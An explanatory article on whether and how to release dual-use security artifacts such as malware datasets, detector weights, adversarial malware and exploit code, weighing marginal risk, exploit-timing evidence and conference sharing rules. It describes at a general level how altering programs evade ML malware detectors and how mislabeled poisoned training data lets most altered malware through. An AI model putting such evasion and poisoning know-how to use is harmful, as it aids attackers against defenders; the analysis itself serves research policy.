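# Gated release of dual-use security datasets and model weights

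## What does a security study produce, and which parts could help an attacker?

Computer security researchers collect malicious programs, write code that breaks into other software, and look for ways around the products meant to stop both. Other researchers need the files from this work to check it, but some of those files would also be useful to a criminal. One answer is gated release, in which the researchers publish the paper but give the sensitive files only to applicants they approve.

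Such files are generally called artifacts. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences whose committees inspect artifacts, defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for use in a study or that the study generated. In security research, artifacts include datasets, attack code, trained models and logs. A common kind of attack code is the proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attacker could use a software flaw. An artifact is dual-use when it helps both defenders and attackers. A single study of malware detectors, for example, can produce artifacts ranging from a list of file names to a working attack tool.

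### Building a malware detector

Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which match files already known to be malicious. Many now also use a detector that learns from examples. Building such a detector takes five steps, and Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) carried out all of them at large scale in *EMBER2024*.

The researchers collected about 3.2 million samples, each an actual file, over 64 weeks. The samples came from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. Nobody can analyze millions of files by hand, so the researchers used the antivirus results to label them. They labeled a file harmless if no product flagged it on a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it. They discarded the files that fell in between.

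The third step turns each file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The EMBER2024 vector has 2,568 of them, which describe features such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, which telltale strings appear and what digital signature the file carries. In the fourth step, an algorithm uses the vectors and labels to produce a classifier, which gives any new vector a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The classifier's learned numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the detector and retrain it.

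The last step is to test the classifier on files not used to train it, preferably newer ones, since malware keeps changing. Joyce and colleagues trained on files from the first 52 weeks and tested on files from the last 12. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless files, their detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. It did much worse on a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first.

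### One study and its six artifacts

Researchers try to get past such detectors before attackers do. They do this by making adversarial malware, which is malware altered so that it still works but a detector misses it. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) made it in bulk by running five existing altering programs on a public collection of real Windows malware. A team that included Jureček made one of the programs, and other people made the rest. The programs make changes that should not affect what the malware does, such as adding unused material copied from harmless software, and then test the result against a detector.

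The main target was EMBER, a standard academic detector from 2018. EMBER had detected 18,750 files in one part of the collection, but it missed 18,441 of them (98.4%) after they were altered. Košťál and Jureček then released 44,347 altered files from that part and 33,596 from the other part for anyone to download.

A follow-up experiment in the same study gives reasons both for and against publication. The researchers mixed altered files into the training data of a new detector. When the files were correctly labeled, the detector got better at catching altered malware. When they were mislabeled as harmless and made up only 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that got through rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

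A study of this type involves six artifacts. One is a list of hashes, which are short fingerprints that identify files but do not contain them. A checker here is anyone who wants to confirm the result.

| Artifact | What a checker could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with hashes | Look up the same files in a malware repository and compare the verdicts | Learn which known files the detector misses |
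| Feature vectors | Retrain the detector and recompute its scores | Train a stand-in for the detector and study its blind spots |
| Altered files | Run them in isolation to see if they still work, and try them on other detectors | Use them, if they still work, against anyone relying on a weak detector |
| Altering program | Make the altered files again, and try the method on new malware | Disguise malware of their own, as often as they like |
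| Weights of the attacked detector | Confirm the score of every file | Rehearse in private until a file passes |
| Harmless files | Measure false alarms | Very little, beyond a supply of innocent-looking material to copy |

How much the altered files could help an attacker depends on whether they still work as malware, which Košťál and Jureček left out of their tests. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), a paper on evading Windows malware detectors, separates three outcomes of altering a malicious file: the file may be valid in format but fail to run, run without doing its original damage, or keep its full malicious function. Only the third gives an attacker working malware in disguise. Košťál and Jureček note that the programs that alter the files aim to preserve function but sometimes produce faulty files. They also found that most of the leading antivirus products held up well against the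 altered files.

The altering program is arguably the more serious item. The altered files are public, so antivirus companies can add signatures for them, but the program can keep making files that nobody has seen. MalwareTotal, one of the five programs used to make the files, got past EMBER 98.67% of the time in its makers' tests, against roughly 75% for two rivals. Its makers had not published the code but gave it to Košťál and Jureček on request.

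The harmless files are the least dangerous of the six artifacts, but legal restrictions make them one of the harder ones to share. They are mostly other people's commercial software, and Joyce and colleagues state that they cannot lawfully redistribute them. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020), an earlier malware dataset, omits the harmless files because of intellectual property concerns.

None of this yet measures a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do without it.

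### Reproducing a result and replicating it

Checking a result can mean reproducing it or replicating it. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines a result as reproducible if an independent group can get it using the authors' own artifacts, and replicable if the group can get it using artifacts it develops entirely by itself. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction, with reproducibility involving the original data and code and replicability involving new data. ACM swapped the two words in 2020, so its badges on older papers use them the other way round.

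Reproducing a study can catch mistakes. One of the altering programs in the Prague study sometimes returned a file unchanged or produced the same output for many different inputs. Košťál and Jureček found nearly 3,000 such cases during final validation and replaced the files. If they had missed the fault, an outsider could have found it using only the files' hashes, since identical files have identical hashes.

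Reproducing a study also depends on someone sharing its materials, which is difficult with malware. Merilehto (2026), in *Malware Detection based on API Calls*, lists the reasons: the samples are sensitive, the law restricts their distribution, and disclosing how a detector works may help people evade it. Merilehto instead used a sanitised representation, a derived form of the data that researchers release in place of the raw material. It was a public set of records showing which Windows functions each program had called. Using those records, without the malware itself, Merilehto rebuilt another team's detector and scored 0.8717 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.8631 the original team had reported.

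Reproducing a study cannot show whether a correct result holds only for the files the study used. EMBER's makers reported that their original model caught more than 92.99% of malware with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Košťál and Jureček ran a later version of the model on their own source collection, before altering anything, and it caught 42.1% of the files in one part and 73.4% in the other. Rerunning the original test on the original files would still have produced the higher figure. The comparison is imperfect because the model versions differ and Košťál and Jureček carried the alarm threshold over from the earlier model, but the threshold is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

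Security research therefore needs both kinds of check. A replicator needs less from the original authors, perhaps only a good description of the method, but has to find new malware samples elsewhere. When the result is an attack, replicating it means building the attack tool again.

### The range of release options

Discussion of release often treats it as a choice between open and closed. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, writing about AI systems, describe a gradient between the two, and treat data, code and model weights as separate components. The same approach suits security artifacts, for which there are roughly six options:

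- Open: anyone can download the artifact.
- Disarmed: the authors release malicious files that they have altered so that they no longer run. Harang and Rudd did this to nearly 10 million files by setting two fields in each file's header to zero.
- Hashes only: the authors publish fingerprints, usually with labels or feature vectors, and readers must find the files themselves. EMBER2024 works this way.
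- Gated access: people apply, and those whom the owner approves receive the files.
- Hosted access: users send queries or code to a system that the owner runs, and never receive the files.
- Withheld: nobody outside the team gets the artifact.

Not every option suits every artifact. Feature vectors cannot be disarmed because they do not run. Hashes of altered files help others obtain those files only if somebody has deposited them in a repository. For AI models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides hosted access into finer steps that stop short of downloadable weights: use through a single application, use through code, and permission to fine-tune the model.

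Weights also differ in how useful they are to someone who downloads them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, which is whether people can use what is available. They estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more. A typical malware detector doesn't need such expensive hardware. Košťál and Jureček ran their altering programs, and the detectors those programs tested against, without using their server's graphics processors.

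Researchers often withhold data without saying so. In *Data to Infinity and Beyond*, Crowder, Lu and colleagues examined 948 papers from seven security and measurement conferences between 2019 and 2023 that offered a new dataset as a main contribution. About 60% didn't state whether the data was available, and the team could obtain only 265 of the datasets.

The options also differ in whether the owner can reverse the decision later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call the release of model weights one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The same is true of datasets. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied datasets of images of people, including DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, which their creators had retracted. Both remained widely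 available through file-sharing sites and in derived datasets, as *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts.

Gated release is only partly reversible. The owner can loosen the restrictions or stop admitting people, but can't take back files that people have already received. With hosted access, the owner can still monitor and revoke use, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists both abilities among the purposes of controlled interfaces. Delay also makes a collection less useful. Detectors get worse as malware diverges from their training data, so if a collection is ungated after five years, a checker will learn little from it about the malware then in circulation.

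## Do attackers use what researchers publish?

Withholding an artifact makes a study harder to check, and it protects people only if the release would have added to what attackers could already do.

### Marginal risk

A simple formula expresses that addition:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up. Suppose criminals have a 20% chance of working out for themselves how to exploit a software flaw, and would then do $10 million of damage. Expected harm without a release is $2 million. If a researcher publishes an exploit, the chance that criminals use the flaw might rise to 50%, but the publicity might also get half of the potential victims to install the fix, reducing the damage to $5 million. Expected harm is now $2.5 million, so the marginal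 risk of publishing is $0.5 million. If the publicity had got three quarters of the potential victims to install the fix, expected harm would have been $1.25 million. The marginal risk would then have been negative, meaning that publishing would have made people safer.

Nobody has numbers this precise for a real release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating the marginal risk of AI models with downloadable weights, which also suit other artifacts. An analyst should name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses, give evidence of the risk the release adds, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An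 incomplete analysis can't show by itself that a release adds risk, though its conclusion may still be right.

The marginal risk of a release depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including existing technology and a more restricted release, and they warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe. If the alternative to open release is gated access, researchers should therefore account for the chance that the gated dataset leaks. The framework also leaves out the benefits of release, so a positive marginal risk does not settle whether to withhold anything.

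In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no malicious users who had succeeded in using open models this way. That rating is now out of date because AI models find serious flaws in large numbers, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) documents. Measuring marginal risk is still a problem, since Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations of open models do not compare them systematically with what was already available. They add that even a good comparison on release day can miss later harm, for instance after someone retrains the model and weakens its safeguards.

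### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a theory of whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or got it from each other. They also gain little if they cannot understand it or lack the other things they need to use it. The people who benefit most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to have done it themselves.

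Different artifacts help different attackers. A new idea in a paper helps experts who hadn't quite thought of it. Code helps less skilled people who, unlike experts, couldn't rebuild it from the paper. Model weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. A team that publishes its method but withholds its code therefore mostly hinders less skilled attackers, which may be what it wants, since there are more of them.

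Whether publication helps defenders depends mainly on whether a good fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. For software flaws, a vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves, so keeping them secret protects people less. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

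Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that AI research often exposes weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. Many misuses of AI exploit habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Detection may not help much either, since an attacker can train a system to evade the detector.

Adversarial malware falls somewhere in between. An antivirus company can send its customers a better detector as easily as a vendor sends a patch, but the new detector does not remove the underlying weakness. Retraining improved Košťál and Jureček's detector against the altered files they had made, but someone can always write a program that alters files differently. The usual case for publishing software exploits is therefore weaker when the flaw is a detector's blind spot.

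Researchers often say that if they don't publish a tool, another team soon will. If that is true, the marginal risk of publishing first is close to zero. Shevlane and Dafoe still want researchers to disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They are right that anyone can use this excuse, so a field that accepts it will publish everything. But their objection does not apply to tools that attackers already have, and Sophos justified releasing Harang and Rudd's disarmed malware on roughly those grounds. A conference writing a policy should count the harm from all the releases the policy would allow. A researcher whose rival has already posted the same code adds much less risk by releasing it.

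### How many flaws get a public exploit, and how soon

Most of the measurements concern CVEs, which are entries in the public catalog of known software flaws. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, examined 75,807 CVEs over six years and found public exploits for 3,164. About 4.1% of CVEs got one within a year. The median time for an exploit to appear was two days, but some very late ones raised the mean to 91 days. Whether anyone published an exploit depended heavily on the type of flaw and only slightly on its official severity score.

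Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, searched more widely. They gathered 470,921 reports from 13 databases, including software projects' bug trackers, and found at least one proof of concept for 21.1% of CVEs. But when eight participants tried to reproduce 150 flaws by following the reports, they succeeded directly with only 42. A typical report lacked about 30% of the necessary components, often details for setting up the vulnerable software.

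So a count of published exploits overstates how many working tools attackers can use as is, but the gap is closing. When Dang and colleagues combined reports from different sources and used language models to fill in missing pieces and diagnose errors, the success rate rose from 28% to 78.7%. Criminals can do the same, so in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone now includes less skilled people.

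Exploits are also coming out sooner. In *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026) searched GitHub for exploit code and found repositories for about 2.5% of CVEs. They did not test whether the code worked. The median gap between a CVE's publication and the first exploit on GitHub fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025.

Defenders are slower. Companies check their logs using detection rules, which describe what a particular attack looks like. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,933 proofs of concept for 7,031 CVEs and studied 45 of those CVEs in detail. Only 37 of the 45 had a rule in any of three widely used public collections. In 33 of those 37 cases, the proof of concept came before the rule, by a median of 22 days. That figure does not cover all 14,933 exploits, and it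 may not hold for other kinds of software, because most of the 45 flaws affect web applications or similar internet-facing systems.

Shoaib and colleagues argue that published exploits also help defenders, even though those three weeks look bad for publication. An exploit's code has to include the requests it sends to its target, so it contains most of the information needed to write a detection rule. Their program, Encore, writes such rules from a proof of concept without running it. The rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. For 12 of those, they recognized the exploit itself; for the rest, they flagged traffic to the vulnerable part of the website, which an analyst would still have to investigate. Encore could not have written these rules if the exploits had been kept private.

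### What happened when exploits came before patches

In *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, the data-analysis firm Cyentia Institute tried to settle whether early exploits help or harm defenders. Kenna Security commissioned the study and supplied the dataset. Kenna sells software that uses information about exploits to tell companies which flaws to fix first, so it had some interest in a finding that exploits matter.

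The dataset covers about 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020 and tracks repairs on 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organizations. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, contributed records of attacks. Cyentia found that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier for flaws whose exploit code was released before the patch than for flaws whose code was released afterward.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) had estimated the shift at 47 days, based on 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. Cyentia advises readers not to get too attached to either number. The gap between the two groups keeps widening, so the measured shift grows with the length of the study.

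People who favor early release say it pushes companies to patch and lets security vendors start building defenses sooner. Cyentia tested both claims. The table adds some figures from SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows*, a news report on the study.

| | Exploit before patch | Exploit after patch |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix, over the first year | 63 days | 53 days |
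| Systems fixed after 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Systems fixed after 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median time until a detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

Cyentia's data support neither claim for the period it studied. The differences in patching are small but in the opposite direction from the one claimed, and signatures took much longer when the exploit came first. Cyentia suspects that an early exploit disrupts cooperation between the people who find a flaw and the people who fix it. The result for signatures might change if companies adopted something like Encore.

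Cyentia also compared flaws with and without public exploit code, regardless of timing. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without it. Among the exploited flaws, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organizations as those without it. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, public code was associated with nearly 30 times as much activity.

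### Why the correlation overstates the effect

The problem with these ratios is that researchers and criminals both prefer to work on flaws in popular products rather than flaws in software that hardly anyone uses.

This could explain much of the difference Cyentia found. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 flaws, 1,000 are attractive to attackers and 9,000 are not. Attackers exploit 30% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the others, whether or not exploit code has been published. Researchers publish exploits for half of the attractive flaws and 2% of the others. Attackers will then have exploited 22% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without, which is very close to Cyentia's result, even though publication has no effect in this example. Publication surely has some effect in reality, but this kind of comparison can't establish that.

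Some direct evidence suggests that the product a flaw is in affects whether attackers exploit it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that before April 2026, attackers exploited 1.8% of flaws at 13 organizations, mostly large technology firms, within two months of publication, compared with 0.9% of flaws at other firms outside China. Cyentia's comparison of software vendors also supports this. Cyentia describes the relationship between exploit code and exploitation as "fairly loose," with Adobe's products far more likely to be attacked than their share of published exploits would suggest.

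The 98-day shift has a similar weakness. Exploit code sometimes becomes public before a patch exists because somebody has caught criminals using it, in which case the attacks caused the publication. Cyentia writes that it ruled out all other explanations for the shift, but it tested only faster patching and faster detection. Detection also complicates the 15-fold ratio. A sensor can count only the attacks it recognizes, and published code helps people write the rules that recognize them, so attacks on flaws with no public code may be easier to miss.

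Flaws that attackers exploit have more popular exploit repositories on GitHub. Akhoundali and colleagues tested whether this is because programmers rush to look at a flaw once the US government lists it as exploited. Activity on the repositories did not speed up after the listing, and it slowed slightly over two-week and one-month windows, so the listing itself doesn't seem to drive the popularity. News of attacks may still drive it, since such news often comes out before the listing.

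Even the recorded dates of first exploitation are unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to measure how long attackers exploit flaws before a fix appears. In their first attempt, 2,225 of the 5,620 dates of first exploitation (40%) were actually the dates on which someone had published exploit code, because a program that collected entries from Exploit-DB, a public exploit archive, had stored each one as a sighting of an attack. The mistake made 458 flaws appear to have been "exploited before disclosure." Correcting it reduced the number to 86.

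A study that used the uncorrected data to test whether attacks follow publication would have compared publication dates with themselves. The researchers caught the error only because their system kept the source of every date. The corrected data still have problems. Of the 3,756 dates in the final measurement, 2,401 are the days on which a catalog listed a flaw, which may be years after the first attack. Only 875 come from a direct observation, such as an attack on a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers.

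A better design follows the same flaw before and after information about it comes out, since the flaw is equally attractive in both periods. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe one such study, in which Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had secretly exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks increased by up to 100,000 times. The popularity of the product can't explain that increase. However, the sample was small, the 100,000 figure is the most extreme case, and the study looked at attacks after the disclosure of a flaw, not after the publication of an exploit. The original attackers may also have become less careful once they had no secret to protect.

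Publication very probably increases attacks, particularly when no patch is ready, but by much less than a factor of 15. The patching figures show no sign that early exploits make companies patch faster. That finding is harder to explain away than the 15-fold figure, because such an effect should have been visible across 13 million machines.

### Criminals who reused published code

Code found inside malware is better evidence than any of these correlations, because it shows that an attacker did use the published work.

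The standard cautionary example is Hidden Tear, a small piece of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key). Utku Sen, a Turkish security researcher, published its source code in August 2015 as a teaching aid. SecurityWeek reported that criminals were using it by the following year.

Sen had expected this and taken precautions. He deliberately left a flaw in Hidden Tear's encryption, and according to Softpedia, other researchers used it to help victims of a criminal version called Cryptear.B. His second teaching project, EDA2, had a backdoor in the software that criminals would use to control their attacks, through which he planned to retrieve the victims' keys. According to Tripwire, this plan failed after criminals turned EDA2 into ransomware called Magic and kept their control server on a free web host. The host took the server down after a complaint,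 so Sen could no longer reach the keys.

Magic's developers then demanded that Sen take his code offline and pay them three bitcoins, and promised to help the victims for free in return. He withdrew both projects. By then, criminals had made more than two dozen spin-offs of Hidden Tear, according to a count by the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab that SecurityWeek reported. Antazo, Gelera and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro found new versions that searched for web-server and database files, suggesting that the targets were businesses.

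It is less clear what would have happened without Hidden Tear. Ransomware was already profitable, and some of these criminals would have found other code. Others probably would not have, since people who build their business on a teaching example are unlikely to be the most capable programmers. They fit the Goldilocks zone very well. Sen's precautions worked once and failed once, which is not a good record for a safeguard protecting other people's files.

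Hidden Tear is a single, memorable case, so it may not be typical. In *The OST map*, Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, searched systematically for reuse of open-source offensive security tools, which people write to test defenses by attacking them. According to Intezer (2020), he built a program that compiled dozens of published code libraries in many different ways and recorded the patterns that each one leaves in a finished program. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples and found many previously unreported connections to known criminal and state groups. PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that the most popular items were tools for controlling a computer remotely and libraries for memory injection, a technique for inserting code into a program that is already running.

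Both skilled and unskilled groups used these tools. Intezer explains that beginners adopt published tools because they can't write their own, while advanced groups, including government-backed ones, adopt them to save time for other work. The Goldilocks theory doesn't account for the advanced groups because it concerns only knowledge, and a finished tool also saves labor, which helps attackers at any skill level.

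Attackers also use closed tools. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports an older count of the servers that criminals and spies use to direct their malware. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits and related tools, was on 1,122 of them, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial product whose source code is not public, was on 1,441. Together they accounted for a quarter of the servers counted. Litvak's matches and these server counts show that attackers use other people's code, but not what they would have done without it. Still, a group that has built such code into its malware has at least found it easier than the alternatives.

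### Does this apply to attacks on machine learning?

Much of the research on evading detectors relies on gradients. An attacker uses the gradient to find which small changes to a file would lower the detector's score fastest. Computing it requires the model's weights or a stand-in model that behaves similarly.

Real attackers do not appear to use the gradient-based methods that researchers publish for attacking machine-learning models. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues brought together people from industry and universities to compare the research with practice. They could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

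No counterexample has become well known since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for systems that detect intruders in network traffic, and explains why. Outsiders can't see the detector's weights or send it test queries, and many gradient-based changes would be impossible in real traffic. The most practical attacks make simple changes without feedback from the detector. Published success rates may also overstate how well attacks work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested methods that fool image classifiers without access to their weights. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the methods did worse against real cloud services.

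This evidence is incomplete, because a defender who finds malware that slipped past a detector can't tell from the file how its maker chose the changes. Some attackers may have computed gradients without anyone knowing. More likely, they haven't needed to, because cruder methods work so well.

Malware detectors are also easier to practice on than network detectors, because a criminal can install an antivirus product and repeatedly test files against it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not compute gradients. But an attacker could instead make random changes, keep whichever one works best, and repeat, which takes more attempts but no mathematics. The programs that alter malware in Košťál and Jureček's study also check their output against a detector, and their users don't need to understand how the detector works.

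The exploit evidence therefore applies only partly to machine learning, and how far depends on the artifact. A proof-of-concept exploit targets a named product and may work the same day. A paper on a new gradient method is much further from a usable attack, and its marginal risk is probably very small at the moment. A finished program that takes in malware and returns a disguised copy is riskier, because attackers have repeatedly adopted tools that save them work. To a criminal, such a program would be much like Hidden Tear or a memory-injection library. MalwareTotal, which described its method publicly but shared its code only on request, drew the line in about the right place.

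## What do conferences, laws and licences require?

A team that wants to share its code only on request usually has to persuade a conference that it has a good reason. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, and the leading security conferences now consider how authors handle artifacts such as code, as well as the paper.

### The conference rules

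USENIX Security, one of the field's four top conferences, has the strictest rule. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) required authors, starting with the 2025 meeting, to make their results public or explain why they can't. The penalty in USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* was immediate rejection, even for papers that reviewers had already accepted.

When authors submit a paper, they list its artifacts and give reviewers anonymous links to them, or justify any omission. For the 2026 USENIX meeting, reviewers judged each justification. If the reviewers disagreed with it, the authors had to provide the artifact or the paper would be rejected. After acceptance, a separate committee confirmed that the files were public and matched those submitted.

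USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which sets the rules for the 2027 meeting, gives licensing restrictions, adversarial risk and harm to study subjects as examples of acceptable reasons to withhold an artifact. Adversarial risk is the most relevant reason for withholding malware and exploits, but USENIX doesn't define it, so what qualifies depends largely on the paper's reviewers. The rules for the 2026 meeting were slightly more specific and mentioned zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no patch yet.

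Under the 2026 rules, authors with a good reason to withhold one file still had to publish the rest. A team with a proprietary dataset, for example, had to publish its source code. For sensitive files, USENIX recommended the restricted-access feature of Zenodo, a public research archive, which requires people to ask the authors for permission to download. Gated access satisfies the strictest conference in the field, as long as the authors gate only what is sensitive. Authors who restricted access to harmless files, even after the evaluation, would lose their acceptance.

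Other conferences ask for less. The table includes the rules of the other three top security conferences: ACM CCS (from its 2026 *Call for Papers*), NDSS (2027) and IEEE S&P (2027). It also includes the Internet Measurement Conference (IMC), which introduced its rule in 2023, according to Crowder and colleagues.

| Conference | Must authors share artifacts? | Reasons it accepts for withholding |
|---|---|---|
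| USENIX Security | Yes, publicly | Licensing, adversarial risk, harm to study subjects |
| ACM CCS | Yes, with reviewers; it encourages public release after acceptance | Licensing, a flaw still awaiting disclosure, safety or privacy of study subjects, premature release of adversarial methods |
| IMC | Yes, publicly | A "legitimate reason" |
| NDSS | No, but it strongly encourages sharing | None needed |
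| IEEE S&P | No, but it strongly encourages sharing | None needed |

ACM CCS wants authors to share whatever they legally and ethically can, but it enforces access only during review. If authors can't share an artifact in full, the conference suggests a partial, synthetic or redacted version that still lets reviewers assess the method.

USENIX also wants reviewers to see sensitive artifacts where possible, even if the public never does, which creates a security problem. To keep reviewers anonymous, both conferences forbid authors from tracking who visits the links, so a team that shares attack code this way can't tell who has downloaded it. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that intruders had broken into HotCRP, the system that handles its submissions, and downloaded about 500 PDF files and attachments. Most artifacts are hosted on other websites, but ACM CCS requires authors to print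 the link in the paper, so anyone who stole a paper could have followed the link.

Researchers also submit security datasets to machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to fill in a checklist, which Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2025) reproduce with their answers in *QUT-DV25*. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters, acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult, and asks for a "best faith effort." Elsewhere in the checklist, it lists gated release as one way to reduce harm. NeurIPS does not reject a paper merely for withholding code, unless the code is central to the contribution.

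QUT-DV25 records what 14,271 Python packages, half of them malicious, did when the researchers installed them. Mehedi and colleagues answered yes to their checklist's safeguards question and promised that any release would go through institutional review and come with ethical guidelines. But in other answers they said that the dataset is already public under CC0, which waives the owner's rights and lets anyone use the material for any purpose. The release is probably harmless because the dataset contains traces of the packages' behavior, not the packages themselves. The researchers also answered yes to the question about statistical significance, then explained that the study had no error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. A checklist may get authors to think about misuse, but a "yes" is weak evidence that they have done anything about it.

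### What an artifact badge certifies

Artifact evaluation is older than the sharing rules. Two smaller security conferences, WiSec and ACSAC, set up committees to inspect artifacts in 2017. USENIX Security followed in 2020, ACM CCS in 2023 and NDSS in 2024. At USENIX Security, at least two committee members review each artifact, and they can award three badges:

- Artifacts Available: the files are in a permanent archive. USENIX's *Badges*, written for the 2025 meeting, made this one compulsory. USENIX's *Submission instructions* rule out GitHub and personal websites, where owners can delete files whenever they like.
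- Artifacts Functional: the code runs, the data load, and the documentation is good enough for a stranger to use them.
- Results Reproduced: the committee obtained the paper's main results with the authors' artifacts.

The last two are optional, and NDSS also makes artifact submission optional for accepted papers.

Even the third badge certifies only reproducibility. A detector that does far worse on other people's malware, as EMBER did, could still earn it. Discovering that weakness takes a replication, and USENIX Security will not accept replication submissions in 2027, so a team that rebuilds another team's attack from scratch and finds that it doesn't work will have to publish elsewhere.

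Crowder and colleagues point out that committee members don't assess a dataset's quality or whether anyone could reuse it when they award badges. The criteria don't include safety either, so a well-documented program for disguising malware could earn all three badges if it ran without problems.

Authors who cannot publish an artifact may still apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges at USENIX Security. Committee members run the files in confidence and keep no copies. This review is arguably the most valuable part of the system for dangerous artifacts, because readers learn that somebody outside the team got the same result. But they have to trust the committee, since they can't repeat the test themselves.

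### How many datasets people can actually get

Crowder and colleagues provide the best measurement of data sharing before it became compulsory. They studied 948 dataset papers from the 3,840 papers that the four top security conferences and three others published from 2019 to 2023. They checked whether each paper stated if its data were available, and tried to open any data described as public.

| | Security | Internet and systems measurement | User studies |
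|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a new dataset | 451 | 163 | 334 |
| No statement about availability | 58% | 53% | 68% |
| Data described as public | 136 | 53 | 98 |
| Of those, impossible to obtain | 13 | 7 | 2 |

Broken promises were a fairly small problem, affecting 22 of 287 datasets. Much more often, authors said nothing about data availability. User studies look worst on this measure, but most of those without a data statement did publish other materials, such as their interview questions.

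Of the 20 security and measurement datasets that nobody could obtain, 11 had a working link to a page without the promised data. Six had broken or restricted links, two had no link at all, and one was a compressed file that wouldn't open. Three more datasets disappeared during the study. Nearly half of the accessible security and measurement datasets were on GitHub, which isn't a permanent archive, so USENIX has good reason to insist on one.

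Independent readers could not understand 16% of the accessible datasets even with the accompanying paper, and needed the paper to understand another 44%. Instruction files in some repositories still read "TODO" several years later.

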